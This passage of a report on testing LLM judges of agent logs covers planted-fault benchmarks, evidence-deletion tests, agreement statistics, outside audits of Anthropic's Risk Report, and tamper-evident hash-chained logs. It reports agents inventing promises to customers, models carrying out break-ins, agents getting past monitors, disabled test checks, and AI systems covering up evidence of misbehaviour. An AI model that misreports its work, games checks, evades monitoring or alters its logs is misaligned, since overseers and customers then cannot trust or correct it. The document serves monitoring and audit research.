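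Deletion tests sometimes show that a verdict depends heavily on the evidence it cites. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tested models that flag unsafe prompts and mark the passages responsible. Removing all the marked passages lowered the average probability of an "unsafe" verdict by 0.44 to 0.81, depending on the data. But a prompt usually contains less repetition than an agent's log, so the drop may well be smaller for judges of logs.

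### What can distort these tests

#### Duplicated evidence

If the shop's policy is also in the system prompt, deleting event 5 removes nothing the judge needs. The deletion score will be close to zero even if the judge read the policy and applied it. An analyst should therefore delete or edit every copy of a fact together, including places where the agent repeats it.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested seven open-weight models that had to name the legal authority behind each verdict. In one task, the models read an excerpt from a US court decision and chose which of five legal holdings belonged in it. Replacing the name of the precedent in the excerpt with "Doe v. Roe" changed between 0% and 21.7% of the choices, depending on the model. The models may have ignored the precedent, or the rest of the excerpt may have made its name unnecessary, and the test can't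 distinguish between these explanations.

In another task, the researchers kept the facts of a human-rights case the same and asked about a different article of the European Convention. The models changed 31% to 59% of their verdicts, compared with 14% to 23% when they only reworded the question. This suggests that the verdicts depend partly on the article. But two articles can lead to the same correct verdict, so an unchanged verdict isn't necessarily a mistake.

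A similar test on confidentiality agreements included 12 cases per model in which the correct answer did change. The models changed their verdicts in 50% to 67% of them. This result is also hard to interpret, because a model that guessed "yes" or "no" at random would change its verdict about half the time. The study is good evidence against treating a named authority as proof that the model relied on it, but the samples are small, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

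#### Edits that the judge misses

A verdict may also stay the same because the judge doesn't notice the edit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, made small changes to scientific claims and had people decide which changes made a claim go beyond its evidence. They compared seven judges at settings where each kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of the edits that mattered. Deleting a hedge was the hardest edit to detect and changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

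A replacement test should therefore use a contrary snippet that is hard to miss, such as "no eligibility check is required". The analyst should also make some edits that ought to have no effect. Chen and colleagues point out that either result alone is easy to misread, because a judge that never changes its verdict will look perfectly stable under the harmless edits, while one that changes it after any edit will look perfectly sensitive to the contrary snippet.

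#### Unnatural logs

An edited log may no longer make sense. Removing event 5 leaves the agent refunding $72 instead of $80 for no apparent reason, which a judge could treat as a new error. If the policy is instead edited to have no restocking fee, the $72 contradicts it. In either case, the verdict may change because the log looks strange rather than because the judge relied on the rule.

In a simulator, researchers can avoid this by changing the environment instead of the text. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) describes a method for judges that watch an agent act. It starts from a successful run, changes something in the environment, and replays the same actions so that the agent fails. The new record is consistent because the simulator produced it. The method also creates versions that lack some early evidence but still end in success. For the refund log, the equivalent of changing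 the environment would be to change the policy in the shop's test system and record the lookup again.

#### Changes that would have happened anyway

Judges can give different verdicts on the same input. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), identical prompts led to different verdicts in one of 200 pairs. When the researchers reran a judge on the same material two months later with a different output format, it repeated its earlier verdict on only 289 of 400 logs. All versions of a log should therefore go to the same model at about the same time, with the same instructions.

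*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) shows how much an unedited control can matter. Khan and Bhuyan had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words of its answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker. After the edit, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available. On three Wikipedia-based question sets, 9% to 15% of citations moved to the altered passage. None had pointed there before the edit, so the copied words caused the change.

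In another version, the researchers altered a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Because they chose only such passages, the citation rate without the copied words was 100%. With the copied words, the model cited the passage again in 79% to 90% of cases, so this high rate doesn't show that the words had a large effect.

The number of repeats also limits what a test can show. With 20 runs, an observed rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate between about 70% and 97%. Twenty runs are therefore enough to distinguish judge A's 90% from its 15%, but not judge B's 90% from its 85%, which differ by one run.

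## Measuring how often an evidence check is wrong

Any check on a judge's evidence is sometimes wrong. Analysts usually count these errors by comparing the judge's verdicts with known outcomes, but this can miss bad evidence because a judge can be right about a run for the wrong reason.

In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) measured this in agents that diagnose faulty data pipelines. They planted a fault, showed the agent only the symptom, and recorded which tables and files it opened before naming a cause. In their example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because one table is serving the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents name that table. One has opened the rates and the payments that depend on them, while the other guesses after reading only the dashboard figure and a build log. Seven models named the right cause 48% of the time on average, and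 an average of 18% of each model's correct answers came after it had opened less than half of the relevant items. All 75 of these unsupported answers came from cases with an explicit error, whose text can reveal the cause.

Judges of agent logs have a similar weakness. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) planted false information in tool results for *SSCBench*. Automated judges could tell that an agent had relied on it but did not reliably find the event where the agent first did so, a failure that scoring only the verdicts would have missed.

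### A refund desk with planted faults

*trajectory-judge*, by Hadi Mohammadi of Utrecht University, tests judges on logs whose faults are known exactly. The setting is a simulated support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm eligibility, then either refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case. Its reply may assert only what the tool results support. The refund tool doesn't enforce these rules, so, like many real payment systems, it will refund an order whose eligibility nobody has checked.

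A fixed script handles each request correctly. To create a fault, a program makes one change to the script's list of actions and runs the new list in a fresh copy of the environment, so the tool results match the changed calls. The original run is the faulty run's clean parent. The test set has 400 runs, with 100 clean runs and 50 for each of six types of fault.

The two main judges used the same model, Qwen2.5 14B. One was given only the request and the final reply, and had to judge the reply. The other was given every step and had to check each one against the procedure. Four of the six faults do not change a word of the reply, so the reply-only judge could not detect them, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs that contained them.

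### Paired discrimination

The reply-only judge flagged these runs because of their replies, which were the same without the fault. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. Skipped checks occurred only in runs that ended in a refund, so the judge seemed good at finding them, but its recall depended on where the program had put the faults.

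Paired discrimination corrects for this by comparing each faulty run with its clean parent:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) ÷ n

Here n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the clean parent. The score equals the judge's flag rate on the faulty runs minus its flag rate on their parents. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that can't tell the two apart scores 0.

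The refund log can be turned into such a pair. It has a second fault, the attempt to refund $80 before reading the policy, so the clean parent has to leave that out:

1. The customer asks for a refund.
2. The agent looks up the order; the tool returns a price of $80.
3. The agent looks up the policy; the tool returns a 10% fee and the eligibility rule.
4. The agent checks eligibility; the tool returns "eligible".
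5. The agent refunds $72.
6. The agent replies: "I checked your eligibility and refunded $72".

Deleting step 4 produces the faulty run, in which the reply has the same wording but is now false. A judge given only the request and the reply receives identical text for both runs, so it gives the same verdict apart from random variation. The pair then adds nothing to b₁₀ or b₀₁. If the judge flags both runs in 37 of 50 such pairs, its recall is 74% and its Δ is 0. A judge that detects the missing check flags only the faulty run, which adds one to b₁₀.

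The table shows the results for the six faults. Δ covers the 251 faulty runs whose parents were among the 100 clean runs.

| Fault | Reply changes | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step judge: recall | Step judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
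| Skips the eligibility check | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops early | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

For the invented promises, the reply-only judge flagged only the faulty run in ten of the 50 pairs and only the parent in two, so Δ = (10 − 2) ÷ 50 = 0.16. It was about as good as the step judge at distinguishing runs with an invented promise from runs without one, even though its recall was 50% and the step judge's was 18%.

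Recall was also unstable. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model and runs but newer model-serving software, its recall on the four invisible faults fell to between 20% and 26%, while Δ remained zero.

The step judge's advantage came partly from its instructions. When the same model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its Δ on the four invisible faults was +0.69 instead of +1.00. It caught every refund with a skipped check or a wrong amount, but only six of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice.

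A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it a recall of 99% but a Δ of about zero. Yet it named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so its evidence was often better than its verdict. The 14B step judge had the opposite problem, detecting 257 of the 300 faults but giving the wrong type for 74 of them.

### Why the judge missed invented promises

The step judge's prompt included the rule that a reply may assert only what the tool results support, but the judge still missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. In one run, the reply ended by telling the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription linked to the order, though no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge marked all six steps correct and called the run clean with a confidence of 0.92.

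The judge had usually noticed the reply. A keyword search of its explanations found that 39 of the 41 misses discussed the reply, and 11 mentioned the invented promise and accepted it. Of the program's four invented sentences, the judge flagged the one about a €10 apology voucher all eight times, but the other three only once in 42 runs. With only four sentences tested, a different set could give a very different figure. Still, the result suggests testing separately whether a judge checks the agent's claims against the tool results, even if the judge reads every step.

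### When faults are rare

The step judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but the 95% interval for its true false-alarm rate extends up to 3.6%, because a judge with that rate would still have about a 2.5% chance of raising none in 100 clean runs.

A rate that low matters when most runs are clean. If π is the share of runs that are faulty, r is the judge's recall and f is its false-alarm rate, then

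precision = πr ÷ (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an analyst runs the judge on 10,000 logs, of which 5% are faulty. At its overall recall of 85.7%, the judge flags about 429 of the 500 faulty logs. At a false-alarm rate of 3.62%, it also flags about 344 of the 9,500 clean ones. Its precision is then 429 ÷ 773, or 0.55, so nearly half of its flags are wrong. If the true false-alarm rate is zero, which the test can't distinguish from 3.62%, its precision is 1.

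When faults are rarer, a smaller share of the judge's flags is correct. If 0.2% of runs were faulty, which is CAISI's lower bound for disabled checks on SWE-bench Verified, then in 10,000 runs the same judge would flag about 17 of the 20 faulty runs and 361 clean ones. Fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct. To guarantee a precision of 0.9 when 5% of runs are faulty, an analyst would need to test the judge on about 735 clean runs and see no false alarms.

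### A test set for citations

Planted faults test whether a judge notices that a run went wrong. To test whether a checker notices bad evidence, an analyst can keep the verdict and corrupt the citation. Suppose the verdict on the refund log is "the $80 refund failed", and the payment records confirm it. The correct citation is the tool result in event 4. Five corrupted versions accompany it:

| Version | Citation | Verdict | Citation should |
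|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Event 4: "timeout, no refund issued" | True | Pass |
| Invented | Event 4: "declined by the bank" | True | Fail |
| Moved | Event 6: "timeout, no refund issued" | True | Fail |
| Cut short | Event 4: "timeout" | True | Fail |
| Irrelevant | Event 2: the price of $80 | True | Fail |
| Contradicted later | Event 4 as before, but a new event shows that the $80 arrived | False | Fail |

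The verdict stays true in the first four corrupted versions, so a checker has to look at the citation to reject them. Working out what happened in the run isn't enough. The cut-short version fails because a timeout alone doesn't show whether the money moved.

For each version, the analyst calculates the share of corrupted citations that the checker rejects, minus the share of the matching correct citations that it rejects. Different checkers should then produce different patterns. If each of the following did its own job perfectly, the results would be:

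| Checker | Invented | Moved | Cut short | Irrelevant | Contradicted later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that searches the cited event for the quotation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A model that sees only the verdict and the quotation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A model that reads the log but judges only the verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A checker that rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

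A single accuracy figure would hide these differences and would depend on the mix of correct and incorrect citations. In this set, a checker that rejects everything judges five of every six citations correctly. The set should also include some correct citations that point to a different event proving the same thing, because a checker that compares citations with one reference answer will reject them. Kwok and colleagues found that in seven of their 64 tasks, an agent could follow a shortest route from the symptom to the cause and still open less than half of the reference evidence.

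Similar sets exist for written sources. For part of the dataset in *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), annotators wrote a sentence that cited its evidence correctly, then distorted it and recorded the type of distortion and why it made the citation wrong. A second person can use the written reason to check that the edit made the citation wrong. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) uses 19 kinds of edit, including reversed causes, exaggeration and almost-correct claims, on about 60% of its claims and leaves the rest unchanged. Most of these edits alter the claim, not the source. A model can sometimes reject an altered claim from general knowledge without reading the source, so corrupting the snippet is a stricter test of whether the model reads the evidence.

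Another useful test is whether confident writing alone can earn a good score. For 50 questions about videos, *AgentVidBench* (2026) includes invented logs that assert the right answer with plausible reasoning but contain no tool calls. An equivalent for agent logs would give a true verdict and a fluent explanation but no citation. *AgentVidBench* also includes a test that removes one specific piece of evidence, and the benchmark's judge responded to the missing evidence.

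### Damaging the log itself

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, applies the same principle to whole logs. A program takes a correct log and damages it, which makes the correct one the better of the two without anyone having to label them. The nine kinds of damage are:

- changing the value of an argument in a tool call;
- removing a required argument;
- adding a meaningless argument;
- replacing a tool's name with another from the same log;
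- inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist;
- dropping an intermediate step;
- changing a tool result;
- cutting the log off halfway;
- padding it with repeated steps.

The judge compares the two logs and picks the better one. Padding makes the worse log longer, so it reveals a judge that favors length. The judge compares every pair in both orders because the order may affect its choice. When KC tested a 7B model on ordinary text in four languages, the model had no strong preference for either position, but it made the same choice in both orders for only 48% to 67% of pairs. It picked the undamaged answer in 66% to 84% of comparisons.

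KC reports no results for agent logs, so it is unclear how well judges do on the nine kinds of damage. The labels are also correct only if the damage makes the log worse, and dropping a redundant step might improve it. A changed tool result may contradict the agent's next action, which gives the judge an extra clue. Running the changed actions again, as in *trajectory-judge*, avoids that inconsistency. In practice, most judges have to judge one log alone, which is harder than comparing two.

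### Checking against human labels

Real logs have no clean original to compare against, so people have to label them. Dubois and colleagues recommend a sample that covers passed and failed runs, uncertain cases and every category the judge can return. The raters should not know the judge's verdicts or what the researchers hope to find. Researchers who label logs for their own judge should read them in random order.

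Their refusal judge, tested on 400 logs, had an F1 score of 0.998 on whether the agent had refused, and chose the right one of four categories 99.0% of the time. But one researcher supplied all the labels, and the paper names both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 as the judge. The team also used the results to revise the judge, then checked it against the validation set again. Testing a judge on logs used to improve it overestimates its accuracy, so the revised version needed to be tested on new logs.

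Labels for evidence take more work than labels for verdicts. He and colleagues had three reviewers practise on five logs and then independently label 120 more, without seeing the automatic labels or the agent's identity. The reviewers recorded whether the agent had relied on the false information and, if so, the exact event where it first did. A fourth person settled every disagreement, even when the vote was two to one. In 84 of the 86 cases where all three reviewers located such an event, they chose the same one. This suggests that people can agree on evidence as well as verdicts when the definitions are this detailed.

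#### Estimating the misses

Reviewers often check only the runs that a judge flags, which measures the judge's precision but not its recall. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling the unflagged runs too. In a hypothetical example, a judge flags 300 of 10,000 runs, and reviewers confirm that 240 of them are faulty. The reviewers then read a random sample of 500 of the 9,700 unflagged runs and find five faulty ones. At that rate, about 97 of the unflagged runs are faulty, so the judge's recall is about 240 ÷ 337, or 71%.

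This estimate is rough because five faults in 500 runs are compatible with a true rate between about 0.3% and 2.3%, so recall could be anywhere from 52% to 88%. Reading more unflagged runs narrows the range. For rare faults, Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader judge to find likely cases and then labelling those by hand. This saves time, but the analyst still has to sample the runs that the broader judge doesn't flag.

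#### What kappa hides

Researchers often report agreement between a judge and a person, or between two raters, as Cohen's kappa. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) gives the formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is useful because raw agreement can be high when both raters give nearly every run the same label. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a formal check and a language model each judged whether the agent's answer was grounded in its tool calls, and they agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 logs. The check marked 20.9% of answers as grounded, and the model marked 6.4%. At those rates, chance would produce 75.4% agreement, so kappa is only 0.09.

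Neither number shows where the two methods disagreed. The paper's figures imply that only about 2.5% of the answers were accepted by both methods, so roughly six in ten of the answers the model accepted had failed the formal check. This is evidence against the paper's conclusion that the model treats the formal check as necessary but not sufficient, because an answer the model accepts should then also pass the check. A table of the four accept/reject combinations would have made this obvious.

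Kappa also changes with how common the faults are. If a judge has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, its kappa against the correct labels is 0.85 when half the runs are faulty. When 2% are faulty, its kappa is about 0.40, although its accuracy is slightly higher. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa is the wrong measure when the correct labels are known, because the aim is then to measure accuracy, not consistency between raters. Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate, is a better measure in that case, and it is 0.85 in both examples. Paired discrimination is the same subtraction, but with each faulty run matched to its own parent.

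Any measure applies only to what the raters labelled. The roughly 90% agreement in *EVIDENT* covers evidence as well as success, but if raters label only success and failure, even perfect agreement leaves the judge's citations untested.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Asking several models to vote seems a natural way to reduce errors, but it works well only if they make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This closely resembles deciding whether a snippet supports a claim. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is approximately

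n_eff = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. At the same correlation, a panel of three, the number that CAISI uses to find cheating, would be worth about 1.7.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost always. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors are probably reasonable differences of interpretation. Still, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem with ten judges, which were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the shared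 errors.

Sampling the same model repeatedly helps even less. In *trajectory-judge*, a majority vote over three samples of the step judge tripled the cost with no measurable gain. It missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those none of the three samples flagged the run. Flagging a run when any sample flagged it would have raised recall on these faults from 16% to 36%, but lowered precision from 0.82 to 0.70 if 5% of runs were faulty.

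Mistakes shared by several judging methods are most useful as cases for people to study. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran five methods on 931 human-labelled runs, collected the runs that at least four methods got wrong, and classified the causes. A majority vote of the five methods would also have been wrong on all of these runs.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

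Researchers plant faults mainly because real ones with reliable labels are scarce. *CatchBench* (2026) gives this reason for planting errors in which an agent relies on outdated or missing information. Planting also supplies the clean parent needed to calculate paired discrimination.

There is good evidence for the objection that real faults look different from planted ones. Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 refund requests itself. A rule-based program found faults in 13 of these runs, all of them early stops, though it couldn't detect invented promises or the wrong choice of tool. The step judge caught only six of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the planted version, the agent tells the customer it is looking into the matter, which is easy to recognise as unfinished. In the seven real cases the judge missed, the agent stopped after looking up the order and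 wrote as if it had resolved the request.

Real faults aren't always harder to diagnose than planted ones. Kwok and colleagues tested three models on both. GPT-5.6 Sol found the cause of 68.8% of the planted faults and 97.4% of the real ones, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate fell from 41.4% to 5.0%. The models' ranking stayed the same, so planted faults may be good enough for choosing between judges, but they are a poor way to predict how many faults a judge will miss in use.

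Planting can also leave traces that make a fault too easy to find. In 75 of the faulty refund runs, the agent refunded the full price, but its reply, which planting had left unchanged, stated the lower, authorised amount. The step judge could have detected this mismatch instead of the fault. When Qwen2.5 ran the desk itself, its reply matched the amount refunded in all 20 refund cases. *CatchBench* recommends testing for such traces with a detector that looks only for signs of editing. If the detector can separate the planted runs from the clean ones, the test set is flawed.

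A planted fault also provides a correct label only for the fault itself, not for how the agent responded to it. In one test by He and colleagues, an airline's tool falsely reported that it had changed a reservation, and agents relied on this report in 101 of 141 runs. The agent had already seen evidence against the report in only 17 of those 101 runs. It saw such evidence afterwards in 27 and never saw any in the other 57. Labelling all 101 runs as "the agent ignored the evidence" would mislabel 84 of them and penalize a judge that read the logs correctly.

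One remedy is to add real cases to the planted ones and report them separately. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that check academic references, combines generated errors with 72 false references that other researchers had found in documented incidents. For agent logs, the faults reviewers find when sampling unflagged runs are a good source of real cases, because they include faults the judge missed.

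## What an outside auditor needs to recheck a verdict

Almost every test of a judge's evidence requires the log, which people outside the organisation that ran the agent often don't have. Suppose an auditor receives the verdict "the agent refunded the right amount" with three snippets from the refund log: the $80 price (event 2), the 10% fee (event 5) and the $72 refund, marked "pending" (event 6). The auditor can check the arithmetic and notice that "pending" doesn't confirm a payment, but can't see the earlier request for $80, which may also have gone through. Only the event numbers show that events 1, 3 and 4 are missing, and they don't show whether anything came after event 6.

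Disclosure is selective when whoever holds the log decides which parts others see. Examples chosen this way are much weaker evidence than examples drawn at random. Suppose a company presents five cases in which its monitoring system caught an agent misbehaving. If an auditor had drawn the five at random from all cases of misbehaviour, a system that catches 95% of misbehaviour would have caught all five about 77% of the time, and one that catches 50% would have done so about 3% of the time. Five catches would then be strong evidence that the company has the better system. If the company picks the cases, either system can easily supply five catches, so they are almost no evidence of the catch rate.

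Well-presented snippets can also make people too confident. In HANSEL's user study, participants could open the full log, but extracted evidence still raised their confidence much more clearly than their accuracy.

### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), whose public version is redacted, has a long section arguing that the risk from misalignment is low. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument is divided into eight claims, one of which is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its own use of its models.

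Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it but made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions after its feedback.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that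 its methods would detect a higher risk.

Someone who read only the public version could therefore have reached the same verdict by trusting the monitoring, which is a worse reason. The difference matters because limited capabilities offer protection only until the models improve.

A company has a security reason to withhold a detailed account of how an agent got past a monitor, because it could help others do the same. The withheld examples therefore don't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. But cases in which a safeguard worked are usually less sensitive, so redacting for security tends to make safeguards look better than they are.

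The reviewers had a similar problem. They had only a report to work from, so they couldn't tell what Anthropic had left out of the internal version.

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, using some additional non-public material, and found that Anthropic's summary of a survey about model use had counted one missing response as a "no". Someone who has only the totals can rarely catch such an error. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show it. METR relied partly on evidence that appeared after the release of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, including its own tests. Outsiders can't gather such evidence about a model that a company uses only internally, so the company's logs are the main record of how that model behaves.

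### Access to the logs

METR has been pressing for outsiders to get more evidence. Its *Updates* page lists a July 2026 post on the access that independent researchers might need to investigate misbehaviour by AI agents. It has also published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk of people losing control of advanced AI.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing the evidence behind claims about risk. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay argues that readers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't also have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing evidence also lets other companies copy what works, lets outside scientists contribute, and makes it harder for a company to hire an overly friendly evaluator. Cotra adds that companies' claims about risk are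 mostly too vague to verify. An auditor can test "the agent skipped the eligibility check" against a log, but would first have to break "the risk is low" into narrower claims.

Preparing evidence for an outside auditor can reveal logs that an earlier search missed. In July, Anthropic reported three break-ins after scanning about 141,000 logs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had used an AI agent to search for relevant logs, and the search missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling logs for METR. It contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

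#### Why companies withhold logs

Developers have three main reasons for withholding logs:

- Privacy: a customer-service log may contain names, addresses and payment details, and a coding agent's log may contain a client's software.
- Security: logs of hacking exercises can include working attacks, and every additional copy is another target. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.
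- Commercial secrets: logs of an AI company's research can reveal how it builds its models.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to non-public data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up rival developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers, who can't see it, might well have read it differently.

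The wider access improved METR's position but not the public's, and it affected what METR could conclude. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same data, agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

#### Partial remedies

An auditor can work inside the company so that the logs never leave it. Abdullahi (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, that METR's researchers would get employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman,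 had promised.

The contract can also limit the damage from redactions. The terms of METR's November work allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the hidden evidence, but they know which conclusions depend on it.

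A third remedy is for the auditor to choose the logs at random. If a share p of all runs is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n logs contains at least one faulty run is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The auditor needs 299 logs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty run if 1% of runs are faulty, and 1,497 if 0.2% are. The company can first remove personal details from these logs, as long as it replaces each name with its own consistent label so the auditor can still tell whether two events concern the same customer.

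Random sampling works well for estimating how common a fault is, but it can easily miss a single serious incident. It also covers only the runs on the list the auditor draws from. An auditor sampling Anthropic's original 141,000 logs could not have found the fourth break-in, because it wasn't in them.

### Making the analysis repeatable

An auditor who has the logs may still be unable to repeat an analysis without the prompts and code. METR's report on how OpenAI's agents behaved in a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had an appendix on methods, but Cotra notes that it did not include the prompts or code. Readers can assess the report's argument but can't rerun its analysis on the same logs.

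Docent, the log-analysis tool from Transluce, has a feature called Analysis Plans that stores these details. A plan is a script that anyone with access can read, edit and run again. It contains two kinds of executable step. A query filters, groups or counts logs by fixed rules. A reading gives a language model the results of a query and asks it a question. For a shop that wants to know how often its agents skip the eligibility check, a plan might have four steps:

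1. A query selects every run in which the agent called the refund tool.
2. A reading gives the model one of these logs at a time and asks whether the agent checked eligibility first.
3. A query gathers all the answers into a single row.
4. A reading gives the model that row and asks it to group the skipped checks by cause.

If the first query returns 100 runs, step 2 calls the model 100 times and step 4 calls it once. An auditor can see from the script which runs the analyst included. If step 1 selected only refunds marked "complete", for example, it would have left out the refund log, where the refund was still "pending". A written summary might not mention that filter.

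The queries also determine what the model can cite. In step 4 the model receives only the answers from step 2, so it can't check a quotation against a log. If it cites a tool result, the auditor has to find the step 2 answer that mentioned it and then open the log. Without this check, an error in step 2 would look like a finding that both steps had confirmed.

Docent stores the result of each step and reuses it if the step's inputs and settings haven't changed. Rerunning an unchanged plan therefore returns the model's original answers, but doesn't confirm them, because the model doesn't reread the logs. For an independent check, the auditor needs to have a model read the logs again, and should expect some verdicts to change, as they did in *trajectory-judge*.

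The auditor needs the earlier versions of the plan as well as the final one, which may not show how the analyst arrived at it. An analyst who tries ten versions of a question and publishes the one with the most welcome answer will still have a repeatable result.

### Tamper-evident logs

An auditor also needs to know that nobody, including the company and the agent, has altered the log. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their behaviour as critical to security.

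A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

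Here eᵢ is the text of event i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two strings. For the refund log, the procedure is as follows:

1. The logging program starts with a fixed value, h₀.
2. When event 1 occurs, the program joins its text to h₀ and hashes the result to get h₁.
3. It joins event 2 to h₁ to get h₂, and continues in the same way up to h₇.
4. It immediately sends h₇ to someone the company doesn't control, such as the auditor.
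5. When the auditor later receives the log, they recalculate every hash and compare the last one with their copy of h₇.

Suppose someone changes the result in event 4 from "timeout, no refund issued" to "refund issued". This changes h₄, and therefore h₅, h₆ and h₇. The person could recalculate these hashes to make the altered log consistent, but the new h₇ would not match the auditor's copy. Without a trusted copy of h₇, the chain offers little protection against anyone who can rewrite the whole log.

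A match proves that nobody has edited the log since the program calculated the last hash, but not that the entries were complete or true when the program wrote them. If the program never recorded event 4, the other six events would still form a valid chain. If the payment tool wrongly reported a timeout, the chain would preserve the mistake. An agent that can write to its own log could also change an entry before the last hash leaves the system. It is safer for a separate program that the agent can't control to write the log and send out hashes during the run.

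The chain for one run also doesn't show whether another run is missing. To fix this, the company can give each run a serial number when it starts and keep a register of these numbers in a separate hash chain. Deleting a run from the register would then break that chain. The company should deposit the final hashes of the register and the logs before the auditor draws a random sample, so that it can't alter the chosen logs afterwards.

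#### Proving that a snippet came from the log

A variant of the chain lets a company disclose one event and keep the others private. The program first hashes each event with its own long random string, sᵢ, and then chains the results:

dᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ eᵢ)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ dᵢ)

To disclose only event 5, the company gives the auditor that event's text and random string, along with the values of d for the other six events. The auditor can recalculate h₇ and confirm that event 5 was the fifth of seven events in the original log. The random strings prevent the auditor from identifying a short hidden entry such as "pending" by hashing likely guesses.

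The auditor now knows how many events the company has withheld and where they are in the log. They can ask the company to reveal particular events, such as the one just before a snippet, or a random selection. They can't check a withheld event for evidence against the verdict until the company reveals it.

### What should accompany a verdict

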